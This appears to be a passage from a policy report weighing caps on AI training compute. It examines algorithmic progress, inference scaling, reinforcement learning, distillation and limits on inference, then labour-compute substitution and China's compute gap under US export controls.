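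Lower estimates have some independent support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, finds that three sources, including Amodei's guess of about 4, all imply a halving time of six to eight months.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catching up, or how fast others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Developers who are catching up know the goal is possible and can use the stronger model to produce training data. Developers at the frontier have neither advantage. If a cap of 10^24 FLOP took effect today, developers would start with about a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. They might approach its level at Scher's faster rate, then improve more slowly once they had no stronger model to learn from.

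### How much compute researchers need for a discovery

Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works, so a strict cap might also slow the algorithmic gains that weaken it. To test this, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, and estimated the total compute of the experiments in each innovation's original paper and the speed of the hardware.

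Many of the experiments were small. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design nearly all current language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which researchers could check without training a whole model. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or one of eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the 36. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

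Barnett's hypothetical limits are also stricter than most proposed caps. They restrict all the computation a research group may use over some period, whereas a cap on training runs lets a company run any number of small experiments.

The published figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so each innovation took more compute than reported. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, and might look for ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett also counts every innovation equally. If the half that required more compute produced most of the gains, a strict cap would slow progress by more than the count suggests.

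Research also requires increasing amounts of computation. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the total rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the typical such innovation to take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow research. The study covers only pretraining methods in open models, so it provides little evidence about post-training or discoveries that companies have kept secret.

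### Gains that depend on scale

A cap would last longer if better algorithms helped mainly in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues present evidence that they do. They took the 2024 study's estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

Gundlach and colleagues first trained small models, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold because they partly overlap. Even after adding estimates from other research for better data and other methods they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in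 small models.

They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that trend continues to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical level for notable models in 2023, the advantage reaches about 350-fold. A better balance between parameters and training data, which also matters more in large runs, contributes another factor of 3.7. All the improvements that work equally well at any size contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

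Researchers invented the Transformer in 2017. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress since then came from using it in ever larger training runs, where its advantage over older designs is greater. Under a fixed cap, runs would stop growing, and so would this advantage. Developers would have to rely on new inventions and better data for further progress, so g would be lower than past estimates suggest.

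*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as a yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At the 1.5-fold rate, developers under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need about 11 years to reach the performance that once took 10^26 FLOP.

A cap could also prevent some discoveries. An idea that works only at 10^26 FLOP may look useless at 10^24, and nobody could legally test it at the larger scale. Such an idea would not help anyone under the cap, but it could matter a lot if the cap ended.

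Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which older design researchers use as the baseline. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of a model's parameters for each token. A series of ever larger models of this kind seems to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with the LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A regulator who based a falling cap on the first comparison would lower it much faster than one who used the second.

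There are good reasons for caution about these results. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusion about 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered whether new methods change how steeply performance improves with scale, and found the effect negligible in its data. Gundlach and colleagues did not run their own experiments on training data, to which Epoch AI's essay attributes most of the recent gains. Their study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and the essay notes that capabilities improved over the following years even when training compute grew little.

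The most direct evidence against a near standstill in algorithmic progress is the decline in training needed to reach a fixed, modest level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, even though the runs needed to reach the target were shrinking and the Transformer was already in use at the start. At that rate, after about five years, developers could do under a cap of 10^24 what once took 10^26. The dependence of gains on scale is a good reason to doubt that 20-fold or 60-fold gains a year would continue for long under a cap, but it does not show that gains would stop.

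### When AI systems do the research

The formula C × g^t assumes that g stays the same, but g could rise if AI systems take over more of the work of improving algorithms. Suppose g starts at 3 and doubles every year. After 2.7 years, a training run capped at 10^24 FLOP could match one that originally took 10^26 FLOP. If g stayed at 3, this would take 4.2 years. A cap on new training runs would not prevent this speedup by itself, because companies could still use their existing models to do research.

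Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in compute or staff, which is close to the situation under a strict cap. They calculate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since companies introduced coding agents. By this measure, progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they see signs that the effect is getting stronger.

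*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) sets two conditions for such an acceleration. AI must become able to do new research tasks fast enough, or the remaining human work will limit overall progress. The compute needed to run AI must also fall fast enough, because with a fixed number of chips, greater efficiency is the only way to run more AI researchers. In both conditions, "fast enough" is relative to the growth of research effort, since ideas become harder to find over time.

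The second condition is met by a narrower margin than the first. In logarithmic terms, running efficiency grows by about 0.92 a year (2.5-fold) and research staff by 0.86, giving a ratio of 1.07, just above the 1 needed. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are too poor. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

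Tadepalli's model includes the compute needed to run AI researchers, but not possible shortages of compute for experiments or training. Epoch AI's essay predicts that such shortages would slow progress considerably, partly because so many past gains depended on scale. A hard cap would slow progress further by ruling out large experiments. AI researchers could still test many small ideas, and judging by Barnett's list, some of those would be valuable.

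### Banning some research

Scher and colleagues give three reasons why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as compute. First, if algorithms steadily became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers, until even ordinary home computers became dangerous. Second, a single breakthrough could arrive without warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, about two years of normal progress. Third, an approach unlike today's neural networks might need so little compute that the cap would be irrelevant.

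The draft forbids research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, but exempts work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, so governments could interview them regularly and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

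Much algorithmic research uses far less compute than the level at which these inspections begin. An owner could keep up to sixteen H100s outside a monitored site, enough to repeat the original Transformer experiments in less than two hours. Enforcement would therefore depend mainly on watching people instead of chips. Scher and colleagues point to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. But a nuclear weapon also requires scarce material that inspectors can track, whereas someone with a better training method may need only a few chips to test it.

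Barnett's *The Closing Window* argues that governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, and describes several ways those restrictions could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States might not let inspectors into classified programmes, so their rivals could never be sure that no secret research was going on. But there are few top researchers, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret project.

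Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It would delay useful discoveries along with dangerous ones, and a government could abuse its power to monitor scientists. But they argue that uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, since it could leave a few people in control of the world's most powerful technology. Readers who think superintelligence is distant, or that developers can make it safe, will find the restrictions much harder to justify.

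A ban on algorithmic research could be useful even if some research continued. If it reduced the yearly efficiency gain from 10-fold to 3-fold, developers under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need 4.2 years instead of 2 to achieve what once took 10^26. If it reduced the gain from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, they would need 11 years instead of 4.2. Because the prize for racing would return later, they would also have less reason to prepare for it.

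The ban would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research, because it relies on interviews and whistleblowers to reveal what people are doing. Barnett suggests that if a model could substantially automate AI research, inspectors would have to check its tasks for such work or allow chips to run only approved models. They would also have to monitor even small clusters that could run it.

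## Inference, post-training and copying from stronger models

Better algorithms let developers train more capable models within the same compute cap. Developers can also make AI more capable without a larger training run, by spending more compute each time a model answers or by building on an existing model. A cap on single training runs may not count much of this compute.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

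Inference-time scaling means getting better results from a model by using more computation each time it runs. The usual method is to let the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it can break the problem into steps and correct its mistakes. A 100-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000 uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^14.

A user can also run the model many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem once in every hundred attempts, 300 attempts give it a 95 percent chance of at least one success. This helps only if something, such as automatic tests for a program, can pick out the right answer.

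In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how far inference compute could replace training compute. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, was that each technique for trading one for the other could cut one kind of compute about tenfold while increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. For tasks whose answers a computer can check with little computation, however, they thought a millionfold increase in inference might replace a thousandfold increase in training.

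Those estimates predate reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares newer models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP scored 70 percent using 111,000 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. But the paper gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold. The training compute figures for most closed models are estimates. Token counts also overstate the extra compute if the model with less training is smaller, because smaller models use less compute per token.

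Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and training gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much, which puts it above MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. Both models score higher on most tests when they reason for longer, but the larger one stays ahead at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token also raises the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gains more from extra tokens.

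Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens, regardless of when the models were released. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no such plateau when it tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated cyberattacks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent. On software engineering tasks, AISI found that an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent.

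The type of task probably explains much of the difference. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. On a medical test that offers no such feedback, every model reached its limit within the standard budget.

Even without a plateau, each further improvement takes more tokens. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million, but takes ten times as many additional tokens.

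Inference doesn't count as training compute, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27. Extrapolating Ruiloba Portilla's figures to the same thousandfold gap in training compute gives a factor of between 3,000 and 16,000, so Ord's estimate is reasonable. But on tasks where the gains from inference level off, the smaller model would probably stop improving long before it caught up.

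### Teams of agents

An AI agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools and responding to the results. In a team, one agent divides a job among others, which may be copies of the same model. Doubleword, a company that sells inference, cites the Chinese developer Moonshot's report on its Kimi K2.5 model. A team of agents scored 17.8 points higher than a single agent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and cut the delay by a factor of 4.5.

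A team of agents can use less compute than a single agent. In Doubleword's own experiment, a single agent used 27.7 million tokens to cover about 7 percent of a collection of files, mostly because it kept rereading its own transcript. A team that assigned each file to one agent used 5.6 million tokens to finish.

Larger projects are harder to coordinate. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the coding company Cursor had a large team of AI agents build a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software. Cursor has since returned to a database program that its earlier team had struggled to build. Such projects need no new training, so no rule for counting training compute includes them.

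### Reinforcement learning on an existing model

Developers pay only once for the many scored attempts that reinforcement learning requires, and every later user benefits.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare reinforcement learning with longer reasoning. On a mathematics test, 100 times as much inference raised a model's score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In general, an improvement that takes k times as much inference would take k² times as much reinforcement learning.

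Developers got large early gains from reinforcement learning because they started with so little of it. Ord illustrates this with a first reasoning model whose reinforcement learning added 1 percent to its pretraining compute. If pretraining took 10^25 FLOP, the reinforcement learning would take 10^23 FLOP, which is the most MIRI's draft would allow for post-training. The draft might therefore let a developer turn an old model that lacked this training into an early reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla cites evidence that on several tests, making a model into a reasoning model was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

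MIRI's limit would be much tighter for a model that had already received 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Another 10^23 FLOP would raise the total by 1 percent, which under Ord's rule would help about as much as a half-percent increase in inference compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying heavily on this rule. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its original chart, and there were few data points. In another, much smaller-scale study, one reinforcement learning method improved results more than twice as fast as another. Developers have also been applying reinforcement learning to new subjects, where they may again be starting from little earlier training.

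A cap that counts both pretraining and post-training would include reinforcement learning, as would the European rule. Such a cap would restrain developers more as they used more reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, xAI already used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would make total training compute 5.5 times larger.

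### Training on a model's own output

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. A developer can give a model a long time to reason, keep only its best answers and train another model on them. The new model learns to produce some of those answers without the long reasoning.

Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model solves hard problems once in every hundred attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. Collecting a million correct solutions takes a trillion tokens, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on those solutions takes only 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so almost all the compute is used for inference. The training alone falls below the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. The European rule includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but a rule that left out the failed attempts would count only 2 × 10^21 FLOP for generating the data.

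Ord considers what happens if a developer repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and played against itself, running its model thousands of times to search through possible moves. Training then taught the model to predict the results of that search, which made the next search better. After 40 days and 29 million games, its rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without search, it reached 3,055.

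Go is an unusually easy case because it has clear rules and an undisputed winner. Ord noted in October 2025 that AI companies had not visibly made the full cycle work for language models, though OpenAI had reportedly trained its o3 model on the output of an earlier model. Ruiloba Portilla cannot observe the cycle directly either, but finds that the conditions for it are in place. For example, the cost of running one standard benchmark at a given level of performance has fallen about 73-fold a year, which makes synthetic data much cheaper.

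### Copying from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a stronger teacher model's answers to a large number of questions. This takes compute both to generate the answers and to train the student. Distilled models often do well on standard tests, but Epoch AI warns that they seem more brittle in other uses, so those tests may exaggerate what the developer has gained.

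Under a cap, a model like GPT-6 Astra could remain available as a teacher even though nobody could legally train another like it. Its students would stay below the cap unless the law also counted the compute used to train the teacher, which the European rule does not. Ansari points out that regulators who rely on developers' own compute figures also cannot check whether a developer has used distillation to get around a threshold.

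Copying can weaken the motive to race, because a leader keeps its advantage for less time if followers can buy its model's answers and train on them (distillation). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, although distillation is only one possible reason for the small gap. But the owner of a powerful model from before the cap could refuse others access and use it to train only its own models. Distillation alone also seldom takes a student model far beyond its teacher. To go further, a developer must first improve the teacher's answers, for instance by having it reason for longer.

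### Paying once or paying at every use

Improving a model through extra training takes a fixed amount of compute however often the model is used, but improving its answers through extra inference takes more compute with every query. For example, training a 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose its answers would improve equally if it were trained on ten times as much text or if it generated 10,000 tokens per query instead of 1,000. The extra training would take 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, while the extra tokens would take 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP per query.

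| Number of queries | Extra compute with tenfold training (FLOP) | Extra compute with tenfold inference (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.4 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| 3 billion | 5.4 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| 100 billion | 5.4 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

For a million queries, increasing inference takes 1/3,000 as much compute as increasing training. If each query were a long job that used a million tokens before the increase, the two would take the same amount of compute at only 3 million jobs.

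A cap on training therefore constrains companies that serve many people much more than a laboratory or military that needs excellent answers to a few questions. Ord makes a similar point about misuse, since someone who wants help with one weapon does not have to pay to serve millions of users.

Suppose that, of the 80 that a cap put out of reach in the earlier contest, 60 comes from mass-market services and 20 from a few strategic uses. If longer reasoning makes the strategic uses possible again but is too expensive for the mass market, the prize is 40 and each side spends 10, compared with 25 without a cap. The cap still removes most of the incentive to race, but the uses that return could include the most dangerous ones.

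Inference costs also fall over time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $500 in two years. Some of that decline comes from better-trained models, so it would probably slow if a cap came with a ban on algorithm research. Better chips and more efficient software for running models would still reduce costs.

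### Whether the advantage passes to chip owners

If nobody may train a larger model, a developer with more chips can still use more inference per answer or run more copies of its models. By Ruiloba Portilla's conversion rates, ten times as much inference per answer is equivalent to only about five to seven times as much training compute, and adding inference beyond a plateau brings no further gain. The developer also has to choose between better answers and more answers. Ord calculates that if each answer takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks.

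Getting capability from more inference makes a sudden lead less likely. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed 100 times as much inference to reach the same capability, those chips could run only tens of thousands. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than human workers, which would give governments some time to examine them.

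The advantage is also easier to share, because a rival can rent chips but not a model that its owner keeps secret. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI compute. But OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's probably faster, while the worldwide stock tripled in 2025. A country that could cut off its rivals' access to chips would keep a larger advantage.

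Growth in inference capacity could weaken a fixed cap on training compute as quickly as better algorithms do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If all of that growth went into longer reasoning on the same number of tasks, it would improve performance as much as a three- to fourfold increase in training compute each year, until the models' performance plateaued. Actual gains would be smaller because much of the new capacity goes to additional users and tasks.

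A cap probably makes the prize for commercial developers smaller as well as different, because they have to keep paying for their advantage and competitors can rent much of what they need. For states competing over a few decisive tasks, the prize may be as large as without a cap and depend more on who controls the chips.

### Lower caps and limits on post-training

Regulators could leave inference unrestricted and set a lower training cap to allow for the gains from it. If they wanted to keep the performance of a 10^25 FLOP model out of reach, a cap of 10^24 would leave room for a tenfold gain from longer reasoning. But ordinary users would lose useful models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the margin might still be too small for tasks such as hacking, where AISI has seen no plateau.

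Another option is a separate limit on post-training, like the one in MIRI's draft. This would also slow later gains from inference. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord attributes the recent improvement mainly to longer reasoning, which reinforcement learning taught models to use well. In one comparison of two Anthropic models, the one with this training could productively use about 30 times as many tokens. But a limit would not remove that ability from models that already have it.

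Most customers who adapt a model to their own needs could still do so under a limit of 10^23 FLOP. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of company documents takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the limit. But users would miss major upgrades to the models they already use.

Ord suggests a two-part rule for compute thresholds, which trigger duties rather than bans. The rule would cover every model pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and models pretrained with as little as 10^24 FLOP if post-training had prepared them for heavy inference. Ord acknowledges that this would make the boundary less clear.

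### Limits on running models

Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per second limits inference directly. A 100-billion-parameter model running at that rate would produce 500 million tokens per second, enough for 10 million agents writing 50 tokens per second each. The ceiling would therefore stop only enormous teams of agents. It would also allow large computations spread over time, since a system at the limit could perform 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a day.

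How much a limit would affect the public depends on what counts as one system. If a billion people each used 100,000 tokens a day from the same 100-billion-parameter model, the service would need about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP per second. A limit on the whole service would lead to queues or higher prices. People would hardly notice a limit on each user, but a developer could split a large project across many accounts.

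Aguirre also describes chips that perform a licensed amount of inference and then need new permission to continue. A regulator could use them to limit the compute for each task, but the limit would block a lot of ordinary work. The Decoder reports that agents need thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's work. A limit low enough to prevent a long cyberattack would also prevent an agent from completing a large programming job.

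The case for limiting inference is strongest if a permitted model could do something catastrophic when given enough computation. The arguments against a limit are that inference already becomes expensive at scale and that most of it provides services people want. Scher and colleagues oppose limits for existing models and would let people continue to use them.

### Limits on internal use

Governments could instead restrict what AI companies do with their own models. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to devote most of their compute to outside customers, or to use only older models for AI research. The first rule would benefit customers because more chips would be available to serve them.

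A company could get around either rule by paying an outside firm to generate synthetic data or to run and grade the attempts for reinforcement learning. That work would look like ordinary customer use. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, which would also stop products from learning from how people use them. A company might also generate a large stock of data before the rules took effect and use it once training resumed.

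Internal use is also harder for outsiders to see. Ord notes that the European duties apply only when a developer puts a model on the EU market. A company could go through several rounds of improvement before then without the public knowing.

### Telling inference from training

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would first establish whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. The heavy traffic between chips during training would help them distinguish the two. But they could not tell from the computation alone whether a customer will read a model's answer or a developer will train on it, because the chips do the same work in both cases.

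Slow network connections would not stop the data either. A trillion tokens of text take up about 4 terabytes. A connection of 100 megabytes per second, slow enough to obstruct large training runs, could carry that out of the building in about 11 hours. Inspectors would have to examine the training data at the site that receives it, as well as track the chips. But in the earlier example, the developer needed only 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train on a million correct solutions. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could do that in 11 days, at a site that inspectors would have no routine reason to visit.

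## What developers compete on when compute is capped

A developer barred from training a larger model can still hire researchers, buy data, stockpile chips, secure electricity, improve its products, guard its own secrets and steal those of others. One objection to caps is therefore that they only shift the race from compute to these other activities. Whether the race shifts or shrinks depends on how well other inputs can substitute for compute and whether they bring the same reward.

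### How well labour can replace compute

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily producers swap one input for another. If companies use 2 percent more compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input largely makes up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the shortage soon limits output, much as extra bakers are little help in a bakery with one oven.

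The table shows how much research a lab produces with 10 or 100 times as much labour and no extra compute, assuming its research depends equally on both. The lab starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of research. The last two columns return to the Tullock contest, in which two rivals compete for a prize of 100. Without a cap, each spends 25, split into 12.5 on compute and 12.5 on labour. The cap cuts each rival's compute spending by 90%, to 1.25, while the prize stays at 100.

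| Elasticity | Research with 10 times the labour | Research with 100 times the labour | Each side's labour spending under the cap | Each side's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 12.5 | 13.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 20 | 21.25 |
| Unlimited | 5.5 | 50.5 | 23.75 | 25 |

A cap on compute shifts all of the rivals' compute spending to labour only if labour is a perfect substitute for compute. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, rivals spend as much on labour as before and save what they used to spend on compute. Below 1, they also hire fewer people, because researchers add little without compute. So even if a cap didn't change the prize, total spending would normally fall. This holds for evenly matched rivals in a lottery-like contest, but Che and Gale's auction model shows that unequal rivals can behave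 differently.

The elasticity matters even more if AI systems can do research, because a company could then multiply its labour a hundredfold without hiring anyone. Its research would grow 30-fold if the elasticity were 2, but only double if it were 0.5.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. Their basic equation is:

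ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and compute per employee rose by an even larger proportion. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. A company's supply of such experiments is its research compute divided by the compute of its frontier training runs. This adds a term to the equation:

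(1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, is now −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

The two results differ because a FLOP became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies bought more compute per employee, which means they were switching to the cheaper input if compute is measured in FLOP, but paying more and more for something they could not do without if it is measured in experiments.

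The data cannot show which version is right. Companies rarely reveal their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across several checks, but in one of them the first estimate switched from substitutes to complements. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. In data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49.

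Most other models assume a value for the elasticity. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets it at 1, as does the formula for software progress in Tadepalli's study of Anthropic. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a value below 1, but that elasticity is between different research tasks, and the paper leaves the role of experimental compute to later work.

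A hard cap would also end the shortage of frontier experiments that produced the low estimate. Companies ran short because their largest models kept growing, and a cap on training runs would stop that growth. A company that spent 10^26 FLOP a year on research could run 100 experiments at the full size allowed by a cap of 10^24, and 200 once it had doubled its chips. Researchers could make good use of these experiments. The low elasticity would hold back research only if regulators also limited total research compute, as Larsen and Dean propose.

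### Chinese developers under US export controls

In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and has tightened the rules several times since. These controls are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on scarce compute. Unlike a cap, they limit the supply of chips rather than the size of a training run, and they bind only one side.

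China's shortage of compute is severe. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

China is much closer to the United States in buildings and electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States.

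Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips it probably contained. They estimated that it held about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

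At 40 percent of full speed, Horinger would need nearly a year to perform 10^27 FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Colossus 2, in the United States, would need less than a month. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Horinger could finish the largest legal run in under nine hours. Colossus 2 could still run 14 times as many experiments, but it could no longer train a model that Horinger could not.

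Chinese developers responded to the shortage partly by getting more from each chip. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 145 on Epoch's capability index. Grok 4 had scored 147 four months earlier with about 120 times as much compute. Most comparisons would show a smaller gap, because Grok 4's training was unusually inefficient, and its compute figure is speculative. DeepSeek also developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, although that count may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

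Developers also competed on price and openness. The German broadcaster DW describes a strategy of releasing dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. Efficiency has limits, though. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked Moonshot's next large model second in the world on a test of office work, but the model took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

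The Chinese state tried to end the chip shortage. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, reports a plan under which 80 percent of the chips would be Chinese, although domestic factories may not be able to make enough of them by 2028. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had also brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about six times the number in the American court cases.

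### How far behind China is, and why

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Estimates from 2026 depend on who chose the tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in the spring, but it looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had selected. DeepSeek's technical paper, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a gap of three to six months.

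The reported gap in average scores between Chinese and American models is small. It was a record-low 6 percent in June, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and around 3 percent by October, according to the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But a small difference in average scores can hide a large one in a particular skill. In a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, described in Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and the top American models averaged 76 percent.

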